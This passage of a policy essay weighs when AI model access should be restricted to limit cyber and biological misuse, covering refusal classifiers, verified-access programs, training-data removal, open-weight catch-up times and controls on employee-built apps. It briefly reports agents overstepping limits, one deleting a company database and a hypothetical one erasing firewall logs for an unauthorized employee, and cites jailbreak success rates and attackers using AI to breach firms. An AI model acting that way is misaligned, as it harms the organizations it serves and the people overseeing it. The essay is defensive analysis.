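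That classification is consistent with the 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues. Anthropic uses the classification to decide which safeguards to apply, and a cautious company should add them before anyone has shown that novices can succeed. The category also starts at about the level of a science graduate, which describes a laboratory technician better than a clerk. Neither the classification nor the trial proves whether untrained people can now build biological weapons.

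For biological hazards, the evidence therefore only partly supports premise 2. Lack of a correct plan stopped many novices, and AI is removing that obstacle. Lack of practice stopped many of the rest, and there is much less evidence that AI removes that obstacle too.

### Whether help for trained people matters more

Some biosecurity researchers think trials with novices test the wrong people. Trained biologists know what to ask and can recognize a bad answer, so a better model should help them sooner than it helps beginners. They may also already have access to a laboratory and materials. By the time a trial shows that novices can do dangerous work with AI, people with more training could have been doing it for years. Aum Shinrikyo's scientists and the suspected anthrax mailer also had training.

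The usual reply is that novices are far more numerous, so they could account for most of the newly capable people, as the non-programmers did in the invented firm. Whether they do depends on small differences in success rates. In this invented example, a biotechnology company has 100 laboratory staff and 2,000 office staff, and AI raises the share of each group who could complete some hazardous project as follows.

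| Group | People | Capable without AI | Capable with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | 100 | 20 (20%) | 30 (30%) | 10 |
| Office staff, small effect | 2,000 | 2 (0.1%) | 4 (0.2%) | 2 |
| Office staff, larger effect | 2,000 | 2 (0.1%) | 40 (2%) | 38 |

If the office staff's success rate rises by more than half a percentage point, they add more capable people than the laboratory staff do. A trial the size of the one by Hong and colleagues couldn't detect such a small change, so its main result can't show which group matters more. The office staff in this example would also need to use the laboratory for weeks without anyone asking why, whereas the laboratory staff work there every day.

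AI may give experts skill uplift as well as scale uplift, because an expert in one technique may be a beginner at the next. A biologist who can do four of the five steps in a project needs skill uplift for only one of them, and unlike a novice can tell when the AI is wrong about the other four. This weakens the argument that AI gives experts only scale uplift because many of them could already do the work.

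The argument about trained people rests on limited evidence. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. If so, manual laboratory work slows experts down too, though they are much less likely than untrained people to fail at it.

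Anthropic has a separate, higher threshold for novel weapons, called CB-2. A model crosses it if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross it. But *Claude Fable 5*, the safety report that covers Mythos 5, calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can therefore be a serious concern when experts use it, even if it is unclear how much it would help a beginner with laboratory work.

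Anthropic again decided that Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, did not reach CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that this decision depended heavily on tests that need a lot of human labor. Tests with experts are slow because, as METR points out, experts are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure, and dangerous research needs closer supervision. Experts also differ greatly from one another. Researchers could account for this by having each expert do one task with AI and a comparable one without it, then comparing that expert's two results.

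When a firm gives all its staff a coding agent, the people who gain a new ability are mostly outside the software department. With biology, however, the employees for most firms to consider first are probably those who already have access to the laboratory.

### Designs for proteins and machine parts

AI can also invent a design instead of explaining a known one. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins, a job scientists usually give to specialized biology models. Laboratory tests found signs that some of the proteins attached to their intended targets, as many protein drugs must do first. UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026) that about one design in nine did so. Specialized models had helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

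An 11% success rate is useful to a trained team. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a team that makes and tests 26 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds. A person without a laboratory can't make or test the designs, so they can't find out which three or so of the 26 bind. Even a protein that binds to its target can have no useful or harmful effect there.

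This kind of AI therefore makes design less of an obstacle than making and testing. That helps people who can already make and test proteins, but it does little for the clerk. It would matter more if a novice could pay someone else to do the laboratory work, because the novice would then need money and a plausible order instead of laboratory skill.

Machine parts and circuit boards fall between proteins and software in how much manual skill they require. A 3D printer does most of the handwork, so the difficulties that Hong and colleagues found at the bench are a poor guide to what a novice could do with one. Suppose the clerk asks an AI to design a bracket for a heavy warehouse shelf, and prints it. The bracket fits and the shelf stays up, but the bracket may be too weak for the load in a hot summer or after a year of vibration. The clerk has no more reason to suspect this than to suspect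 a missing access rule in the delivery tracker. An engineer would calculate the load, add a safety margin and test a sample until it broke.

A bad bracket can hurt only the people near it unless the clerk prints many copies or sells it, whereas a bad access rule can expose every customer at once.

A lack of tacit knowledge is probably less of a barrier to making a dangerous object than to working with dangerous biology, because parts don't die, a failed part is visible more often than a failed culture, and the next attempt may take an hour instead of a week. The maker still needs a machine and suitable materials, and sellers can put checks on these even when the buyer designed everything at home with an open-weight model. For example, they can screen DNA orders or limit what a 3D printer will make.

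## When restricting access to a model is warranted

A seller of DNA or machine parts can check a customer only when an order arrives. An AI company can act earlier by restricting access to its model, either for all uses or only for certain tasks. Premise 4 requires that the restriction be hard to evade and that the harm it prevents outweigh the useful work it blocks.

### Five tests

Five questions help to decide whether a gate is warranted.

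1. How bad is the worst outcome?
2. Does the model remove the bottleneck? If attackers lack a material, withholding the model changes little.
3. How many legitimate users does the gate block, and how much does each of them lose?
4. How easily can people avoid the gate, for example by switching to another model?
5. Could someone stop the harm later instead?

The answers differ a lot between hazards.

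| Test | Leaky delivery tracker | Break-in at a firm with outdated software | Engineered virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | Strangers copy customers' addresses | Stolen records and weeks of lost business | Millions of deaths |
| Does AI remove the bottleneck? | Yes, for good applications as well as bad ones | Largely, now that agents are common | Partly, since laboratory skill and materials are still necessary |
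| Honest users whom a block would affect | Almost everyone who builds software | Security staff and many programmers | Some biologists |
| Ways to avoid a block | Any other coding model | An open-weight model | An open-weight model, though it can't supply materials |
| Chance to stop the harm later | Good, if someone notices early | Fair, if the firm monitors its network | Poor once the virus spreads |

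Restricting the model makes no sense for the delivery tracker. The same request can produce a secure tracker or one that leaks data, so a restriction that blocked the leaky version would block the secure one too.

A rough formula combines the five answers:

harm prevented per malicious user = H × u × (1 − a) × (1 − s)

Restricting access to a model is warranted when the harm it is expected to prevent per malicious user, H × u × (1 − a) × (1 − s), is larger than the combined loss to honest users for each malicious one. H is the harm a successful attack does, u is how much the model raises the user's chance of success, a is the chance that the user gets around the restriction, and s is the chance that someone would stop the attack later.

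Suppose again that there are 9,999 honest users for each malicious one. The model raises a malicious user's chance of success by 5 percentage points, half of the malicious users avoid the gate, and defenders would stop 20% of the attacks anyway. For each malicious user, the gate then prevents an average of 2% of H, the damage from a successful attack (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8). If the gate costs each honest user $10 worth of time, the total cost is about $100,000, so the gate is worthwhile when H is more than $5 million. That threshold rises to $500 million if the gate costs each honest user $1,000. Robbing one golf course would reach neither threshold, shutting down a large hospital might reach the lower one, and an epidemic would exceed both.

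Restricting access to a model prevents nothing if every malicious user can get around the restriction, however bad the attack would be. An argument for restrictions therefore can't rest only on the size of a possible catastrophe.

### Refusals and classifiers for everyone

The mildest restriction lets anyone open an account but blocks certain requests. A company can train the model to refuse them, filter them out with classifiers, or do both.

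Anthropic took this approach with Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public on June 9, 2026. *Behold Mythos!* reports that classifiers flag prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). Anthropic explains that on some topics, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. If the clerk at the wholesale firm asks Fable 5 to repair the tracker's login page and a classifier mistakes the request for an attack, the clerk can still get help from the weaker model.

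This mild response is sensible because most flagged requests are probably honest. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier flags 95% of the malicious requests and 1% of the honest ones. For each malicious request it catches, the classifier also flags about 105 honest ones. A company that closed every flagged account would lose about a hundred customers to stop one attacker. If it instead sends flagged requests to an older model, each honest user loses very little.

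How easily people can get around this gate varies between models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards of the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's maker, Zhipu AI. A determined attacker would also try harder techniques, and the man who broke into 14 companies got plenty of help from Claude, although probably from models older than Fable 5.

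An attacker can also switch to another model, which even a perfect classifier on Claude would not prevent. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, the previous version of GLM, refused none of the cyberattack or hazardous biology tasks.

Classifiers may also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to other models. A US official has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its open-weight Kimi K3 on Claude's answers. The Decoder suggests that if Moonshot did so, advanced attack skills would be rare in the training data, because Anthropic's classifiers block requests for them. This would explain why Kimi K3 was much better at general tasks than at hacking. NIST reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the most capable US models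 reached step 28.5. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking skills. Its next model scored far higher on a different hacking test about three months later, so if the classifiers held Moonshot back, it wasn't for long.

### Verified access for approved users

A stricter approach is to limit access to people or organizations that the company has approved. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Fasano and colleagues describe as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. The company limited access to members of Project Glasswing, who would use the model to find flaws in important software before criminals did.

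About 50 organizations took part in Project Glasswing at first. According to SecurityBrief, about 40 of them build or maintain critical software infrastructure, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. The company then invited about 150 more organizations, each of which had to meet its requirements.

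This restriction blocked almost everyone, but many of them still benefited. A wholesale firm that can't use Mythos gets a safer web browser when the browser's maker repairs a flaw that Mythos found. Small software companies outside the project benefited less, because nobody was using the model to check their code. The restriction was also hard to get around at first, because no comparable model was available to the public. The software developer Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser. Because attackers could have done serious harm with the model and had no easy alternative, the restriction was justified for a few months, even though it excluded nearly everyone.

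When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, it did not expect to make the model generally available. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public model of the same class followed in less than three months. Anthropic says this model, Fable 5, shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which only a small number of trusted partners received.

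Offering two versions of a model burdens honest users less than vetting everyone or refusing everyone's risky questions. A clerk gets a very capable model without proving anything, and a bank's security team can apply for the version that doesn't refuse its questions. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) mentions OpenAI's project for defenders, Daybreak, alongside Glasswing. Such programs still need a good way to decide whom to approve. If approval takes two months, a small firm under attack today will use something else.

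### Removing dangerous material from training

Neither of these restrictions works on an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. When training such a model, the maker can instead leave dangerous material out of the data so that the model never learns it.

Moonshot says it cut the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in November 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

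| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, without cyberattack material | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with that material | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the version with the material had gained 57.2 percentage points over Kimi K3, and the removal took away only 9.5 of them, about a sixth. An attacker can get a few more points by downloading DeepSeek's model instead.

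Removing texts about cyberattacks from training data probably achieves so little because attacking software mostly takes ordinary programming skill. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for cyber tasks, and attributed its hacking ability to its coding and reasoning. A company could therefore remove every such text and still produce a model that is good at attacking software, as long as the model can read code and notice mistakes in it.

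Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data may work better in biology, where more of the dangerous knowledge is about particular organisms. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a case in which researchers partly reversed such an omission. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, had left out viruses that infect humans. Other researchers then trained the model further on the missing kind of data and restored a modest ability to predict the behavior of one such virus. Few novices could do this themselves, but they could use the result if one skilled person published it, just as many people used one teenager's computer-virus kit.

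Removing material from a model does little harm to honest users if the rest of the model stays intact. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%, so a clerk building a delivery tracker would hardly notice the missing material. Security testers lose a little of the ability that attackers lose, and they can't apply for an exception. The removal was worth doing because legitimate users lost so little, but it doesn't make an open-weight release safe.

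### The objection that defenders lose more than attackers

A request to find weaknesses in a server looks much the same whether it comes from a security tester or an attacker. Help Net Security suggests that it may be impossible to tell the two apart reliably. The researchers who studied the intruder with 14 victims oppose broader refusals, because defenders would accept them while attackers would switch to older or less restricted models.

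In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that defenders gain more from AI than skilled attackers do. Defenders are far more numerous, have more computing power, and can check their own software before they release it, while skilled attackers can already get into almost any organization without AI. Saxe concludes that companies should make the best closed models widely available for security work, while watching for abuse and responding quickly when they find it.

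Switching to an open-weight model can also be cheaper, which supports the objection. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long simulated attack at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

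However, Saxe also expects attackers to avoid closed models, where a company can monitor and block them. The hackers Talos studied mostly used closed models anyway. Restrictions on these models can therefore affect real attackers today, especially beginners, who may not know how to set up an alternative. Half of the people with AI in RAND's trial had a request refused, and a beginner who is refused several times may give up.

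This advantage could disappear if closed models became much stricter. The attackers may be using Claude because it is convenient and rarely stops them. If so, a broad ban would drive them away and hinder only the defenders. It would be better for a company to let everyone ask how to repair a flaw and reserve help with building a complete attack for approved users. That distinction is imperfect because testers often need a working attack to convince a software maker that a flaw is serious.

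The objection is weaker in biology, but it still applies. Security staff everywhere need to test their own networks, whereas few people have an honest reason to ask how to make a virus spread more easily. Some vaccine researchers do, however, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that weapons work and ordinary biology often need the same materials and technology. Blocking these requests from the general public would do little harm to society if the few researchers who need answers can get verified access.

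### How much time a restriction buys

Restricting access to a model can give defenders time to prepare, even if attackers will eventually get around the restriction. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability appearing in the most advanced models and becoming available to anyone. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

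Toner wrote the essay in 2025 in reply to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They wanted to track advanced chips, guard model files and add safeguards to indefinitely keep terrorists from getting models they could misuse. Toner thinks this can't work for long, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. The newest models need ever more computing power, but something that once took a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put this delay at a year or less.

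Nuclear weapons are different because their main ingredient has stayed scarce. According to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, international controls on them took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were still only "somewhat enforceable". Even that much enforcement was possible because the weapons require enriched uranium. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium in a bomb kept shrinking. Eventually, inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium.

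Researchers measure the buffer by how long ago a closed model first matched today's best open-weight one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in overall ability on December 3, 2026, up from 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so any single figure depends partly on the date. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

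In cybersecurity the gap seems to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found a gap of six to seven months and ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. In July, AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Both results predate the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's files, so the gap may have shrunk since. But public tests can make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, perhaps because some models had learned from the public questions.

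Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and restricted access to it. GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similarly strong at building attacks, came out in August, so the restriction gave defenders between four and five months.

Whether restricting access to a model gives defenders enough time depends on how quickly repairs reach people. Suppose a software maker takes two months to find and repair a flaw, and attackers get a comparable model after five. Every firm that installs updates monthly is protected in time. Among firms that update once a year, at random dates, only a quarter install the repair in the remaining three months. The delay is therefore less likely to protect firms that update rarely, even though they need it more.

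Publishing a fix can also help attackers work out what the flaw was. In experiments by Ament and colleagues, GLM-5.3 exploited flaws in six recent releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had already published fixes for these flaws but had not yet delivered them to users. More time before open-weight models catch up helps little if each fix creates a new opportunity for attackers, so software makers also need to deliver fixes faster.

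The people who repair software flaws may not be able to keep up. In October 2026, researchers disclosed so many serious flaws that some called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when the risks of AI hacking started to become real. Lambert also thought the strain on emergency security teams looked like "the system working", since more people were now repairing software. Both interpretations may be right, because finding a flaw before attackers do helps only if defenders have time to fix it.

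*Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Risky Business, June 2026) overstates the case when it argues that open-weight models have already made the restriction on Mythos pointless. A month later, AISI found that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind. The argument does apply to permanent restrictions, however. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more companies develop it, and recommends reducing the harm that a given level of access does.

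Toner doesn't promise that this will be enough. Several dangers could arise at once, or a new technique could suddenly make public models much better at hacking. Toner supports keeping new models private for a while and improving forecasts of dangerous abilities, because both lengthen the buffer.

Defenders can also do less with a few months in biology than in software. Toner's suggestions for biology include checks on DNA orders, stockpiles of protective equipment, and broad vaccines. In half a year, a government could extend an existing check or buy masks, but it couldn't develop and test a universal flu vaccine. The buffer may also not be equally long in both fields, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests. The case for restricting biological help rests mainly on how bad an epidemic would be and how few honest users the restrictions block.

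### Whether an employer's account proves a legitimate user

An employer's account is an obvious form of evidence for companies that verify users. The employer usually knows who the employee is, can review what they do, and can discipline or sue them. An outsider would first have to get hired, set up a convincing company or steal a login. Relying on employer accounts also takes little effort from honest users, since a firm can prove its identity once for thousands of staff. Project Glasswing already approves organizations, so this would extend an existing practice.

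The argument against relying on accounts is that an account shows where someone works but not what they intend to do, so a dishonest clerk can have a genuine one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that insiders in general can bypass verification, which makes a model's own safeguards less effective. An account is also only as trustworthy as the computer it is on. In one case, an intruder used a copy of Claude Code stolen from a developer.

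Treating every employee as approved would also give far too many people access. Suppose one person in 10,000 is willing to use a model for an attack. If a firm with 10,000 employees gives them all a version with fewer safeguards, the chance that at least one such person gets it is 63%. If the firm gives it only to its 20 security specialists, the chance is 0.2%. Specialists can do more damage than clerks, but they would have to be hundreds of times as likely to misuse the model for the two risks to be equal.

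Requiring users to have an employer would also exclude people with good reasons to use these models, such as students, independent researchers, and volunteers who maintain software that large companies depend on. They need another way to qualify, perhaps a record of published work or a recommendation from an organization that has already passed the checks.

An employer's account should therefore count as evidence of who the user is, but not of their purpose. That is enough for ordinary building, so the clerk should be able to make a delivery tracker without explaining why. For help with complete attacks or dangerous biology, the AI company should ask the employer to name the people whose jobs require it and to review how they use it. The clerk would not be on that list, so a request for such help from the clerk's account would be a reason to look more closely.

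## When restricting publication, data connections or supplies is warranted

An employer or a supplier can also restrict what happens to a draft after the model finishes it. A delivery tracker that uses invented customers and runs only on a clerk's own screen can't expose anyone's address. The danger begins when the clerk publishes it or connects it to the real customer database. Similarly, a weak shelf bracket design endangers nobody until someone prints it and puts a load on it.

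Restricting publication, data connections or supplies burdens fewer honest people than restricting the model does. Only about one in nine projects in the GitHub collection that Deng and colleagues searched went live, so a restriction on publication would not affect most projects. A reviewer at that stage can also examine the program itself, whereas a classifier must predict from a request what the user will build.

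A draft is harmless only if the AI can't access live systems while building it. Lawfare mentions a coding assistant that deleted a company's database. Employers can avoid this by having agents build with made-up data and connecting the program to real data only once it is finished.

### Private by default

The least burdensome restriction is to make new applications private by default. This prevents the accidental exposure of internal tools, and builders who want an audience need only an extra click or two. The settings that Lovable, Replit (2026), Base44's *Managing access* and Netlify describe show that the platforms have partly adopted this approach.

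| Platform | Change | What is still public by default |
|---|---|---|
| Lovable | Made projects private to the workspace by default in late 2025, and ended public projects on April 22, 2026 | Published applications |
| Replit | Extended private publishing to its cheaper plans in May 2026 | Applications from personal workspaces |
| Base44 | Suggests an audience based on what the application looks like | Applications that resemble public websites |
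| Netlify | Lets existing teams make their new projects private by default | Projects that were already public |

Making a Lovable project private hides the source code and the builder's chats with the AI, but it doesn't affect who can visit the finished application. A separate setting controls that, and it defaults to "Anyone" even on the Business and Enterprise plans. A clerk who has heard that Lovable projects are now private could reasonably assume that the tracker is too.

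Changing the default setting on Lovable, Replit or Netlify also leaves existing applications public, so a company with 500 of them would still need someone to go through them. Replit explains that to change the audience of a live application, its owner must unpublish it, choose a new audience and publish it again. Many owners will therefore probably keep their first choice.

A private default also can't protect an application that outsiders need to use. The clerk's customers use the tracker to look up their parcels, so the clerk will make it public, and its protection will then depend on the access rules.

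The platform itself can also fail. In July 2025 the security firm Wiz found a flaw that let outsiders register for private applications on Base44, according to TechRadar's *Another top vibe coding platform has some worrying security flaws*. In February 2026 Lovable accidentally reopened access to the chats of public projects, as it admitted in a statement quoted by Enterprise Security Tech. These failures are a reason not to rely on the setting alone, but they don't justify a public default. A platform can fix its own mistake for everyone at once, as Lovable did, but under a public default thousands of clerks would have to correct their settings one by one.

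The Power Apps exposure is still the best evidence for private defaults, but no platform appears to have published a count of exposed applications before and after switching to them. Lovable and Replit could each produce such a count from their own records.

### Finding the applications

An employer can't review or close an application it doesn't know about. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made this point in September 2026 guidance, which ITPro quoted in the title of its article *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*. The NCSC cited Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved.

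Several platforms now compile the list automatically. Base44's *Security Center* shows administrators each application's owner, audience, known risks and latest scan, and lets them unpublish many at once. Microsoft's inventory covers applications, automated workflows and AI agents, including those that employees build by chatting with its Copilot assistant, according to a notice that itelio reproduces. Each list includes only what people built in that vendor's product under the employer's account, so none would show an application that a clerk built in Replit after signing up with a private email address.

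The employer has to look from outside to find those applications. IANS's *Easy-to-Build, Easy-to-Expose* (2026) quotes the security adviser Adrian Sanabria, who points out that if Red Access could find exposed applications and connect them to businesses, the businesses can do the same. Searching the main platforms' web addresses for the company's name each month would take a few hours. Such searches might have found many of the 5,000 corporate applications before Red Access did.

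An inventory of applications makes the other controls possible and can shorten a leak, though it prevents nothing by itself. The main objection is that it helps employers watch their staff. A good inventory needs only each application's name, owner, audience and data sources, not what the owner typed to the AI.

Strict enforcement can also make the list less complete. If a company disciplines a clerk for registering a homemade tracker, other clerks will probably not register theirs. The NCSC warns that staff adopt unassessed tools when security policies don't meet business needs. It therefore advises employers to reduce unapproved AI rather than eliminate it, and to encourage open discussion of the tools that staff want (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*).

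### Review before release

Since June 2026, Lovable's automatic scan before publication has taken 10 to 15 seconds. Lovable (2026) says this scan doesn't analyze the application's own code for logic errors. A deeper scan does and takes two to four minutes, but builders have to start it themselves unless an Enterprise administrator schedules it. Most of the access-control flaws that Deng and colleagues found were in server code, so the quick scan probably misses many of them.

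An employer can block publication over critical findings, but this leaves a large gap because findings that the builder chooses to ignore no longer count. Lovable recommends the block to every workspace but says that passing it doesn't prove an application is secure. Base44 tells users that they are responsible for their applications' security settings.

Human approval can catch problems that a scan can't, such as a tool that nobody should have built. On Lovable's Enterprise plan, a company can require an administrator to approve applications that are public or that connect to other services. The administrator receives a note from the builder and a screenshot. A screenshot can reveal a fake bank login page but not a missing access rule, so an administrator who relies on it will approve trackers that expose data as well as secure ones.

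Approval also covers later versions. Lovable says an approval ends when there is a change to something the policy checks, such as the audience or a connected service, and that approvals for public applications also expire after 14 days unless the company sets another period. Within that period, the clerk could ask the AI to rewrite the whole login system and publish the result without a new request. Ending the approval when a new data source appears is a sensible compromise, because checking every small correction would recreate the months-long queue that led employees to these tools.

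There is little direct evidence that reviews work. Government reviewers missed the Power Apps problem, but the audit by Deng and colleagues found hundreds of real flaws. A review seems useful if the reviewer reads the code and tries to open other people's records, which takes hours.

### Reviewing 1,000 applications or 50

Those hours limit how many applications a company can review. Suppose, using assumed figures throughout, that a company has 1,000 employee-built applications, of which 50 handle personal data and 20 of those 50 have a serious leak. A full review takes six hours and finds 80% of such leaks, and one reviewer works 1,600 hours a year. The company can review every application, or it can first spend ten minutes on each to find out what data it uses, which identifies 45 of the 50 that handle personal data.

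| | Review all 1,000 | Sort first, then review |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | None | 167 hours |
| Full reviews | 6,000 hours | 270 hours |
| Total | 6,000 hours | 437 hours |
| Time for one reviewer | 3 years and 9 months | A little over 3 months |
| Serious leaks of personal data found | 16 | About 14 |

Reviewing every application takes about 5,560 extra hours and finds one or two more leaks. It may do worse in practice, because applications keep leaking while they wait for review. If the reviewer takes all 1,000 in random order, the average application with personal data waits almost two years.

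This comparison leaves out leaks in the other 950 applications, which could still be serious. An application without personal data may hold unreleased financial results or a key to the company's payment account. The sorting criteria should therefore also include whether an application can move money, change records in another system or affect anyone's physical safety. If that adds 50 applications, the total rises to 737 hours, still about an eighth of the time needed to review everything.

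The company can check the rest automatically. At three minutes each, deep scans of 950 applications would take under 48 hours of computer time. The results contain many duplicates and false alarms, so the company could have a person review only the critical findings.

The energy company Centrica has a collection of about this size. Collab365's *Centrica runs 1,100 Power Platform apps under strict governance controls* reports that 430 employees build applications there and 13,000 people use them. Centrica keeps the applications in Microsoft's "managed environments", where administrators can enforce rules, and a dedicated team maintains those rules. Microsoft estimates the savings at roughly $10 million, or about $9,000 per application. Microsoft sells the product, so the estimate may be generous, but it gives some idea of what a company would lose by banning employee-built applications.

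### Limiting what an application can reach

Reviewers will miss some flaws, so it helps to limit the data an application can read. If the wholesale firm's tracker can read only the 2,000 customers with deliveries this week, a missing access rule exposes those customers rather than all 40,000. Read-only access also prevents a faulty program, or a stranger who gets into it, from changing the records.

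This control also works against deliberate harm, because it doesn't depend on anyone's good intentions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a hypothetical case. A company gives an agent broad access so that it can install security updates. A dishonest employee asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the evidence, although the employee wasn't authorized to delete it. The agencies recommend giving each agent only the permissions its task requires, and no ability to alter logs.

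They also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Greenberg, in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*, reports an equally strict rule from the NCSC, that an agent isn't ready for use if the organization can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. Taken literally, such advice would rule out much of what companies already do with agents. Companies can follow it more easily if the agent builds the tracker with invented customers, because only the finished tracker, an ordinary program, needs real customer data.

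Platforms have begun to offer narrower permissions. In October 2026, Base44 began letting people who share a data connection with colleagues make it read-only, and its scan began to flag private details, such as email addresses, in records that anyone can open (Base44, 2026). Microsoft lets administrators control which services can exchange data, and its *Activating Managed Environments* notes that the default environment, where many employees start building, is often the most restricted. The strongest controls cost extra because managed environments require premium or pay-as-you-go licenses (Sanfilippo, 2024, *Managed Environments Are Critical for Governance*).

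Narrow permissions also slow work down. The clerk will discover in the second week that the tracker needs phone numbers too, and will have to ask for them. If the answer takes a month, the clerk may export the whole customer list to a spreadsheet and upload it, which is worse than the original problem.

Nobody seems to have measured how much harm limited permissions prevent in employee-built applications, and the official guidance rests on expert judgment and invented scenarios. The case for limits is still strong because a program can't leak records that it can't read, whatever mistakes its code contains. The NCSC's principles for vibe coding follow the same reasoning. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*, they include fixed rules on what code can do even after an attacker takes control of it, and hosting that protects against bad code of any origin. The NCSC admits in The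 Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks* that "no one yet knows exactly what we need to introduce".

### Protecting agents' credentials

Limited permissions also restrict anyone who steals an agent's login details to the data and services that the agent could use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys that organizations never change, share between agents or protect badly. They recommend giving each agent its own identity, keeping a register of agents, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on it.

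A stolen key works for less time if the company replaces its keys frequently. If a key lasts a year and someone steals it at a random moment, it works for another six months on average. If the company replaces it every week, the average falls to three and a half days. One group in Anthropic's 2026 report used a stolen key for about three weeks. Weekly replacement would have cut that to a week at most, unless the group could steal the new key in the same way.

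Clerks are unlikely to manage keys well, so the platform has to do most of this for them. When a Base44 user pastes a key into the chat, Base44 now moves it to protected storage and leaves only its name in the conversation. In August 2026, Replit added a way to replace a live database's credentials and an automatic check for passwords written into code (Replit, 2026). Programs will occasionally break when someone replaces a key and forgets that they still use the old one, but this is a small drawback given how often stolen access appears in the recorded attacks.

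### Whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act applies

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to design software products securely. It covers products supplied on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. It therefore almost certainly doesn't cover a tracker that only the firm's own staff use.

Whether the Act applies is less clear once outsiders use the tracker. If customers only look up their parcels on a website, it probably still doesn't apply, because it covers online services mainly when a product needs them to work. If the firm instead gives customers a phone app, it may well count as a manufacturer, even though a clerk made the app in an afternoon. Under the text adopted in 2024, the Act's main duties begin in December 2027.

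The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already requires organizations to keep personal data secure, including the addresses in the tracker, and it makes no exception for internal tools. But it largely lets employers choose the security measures, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews the tracker before the clerk publishes it.

### Screening DNA orders

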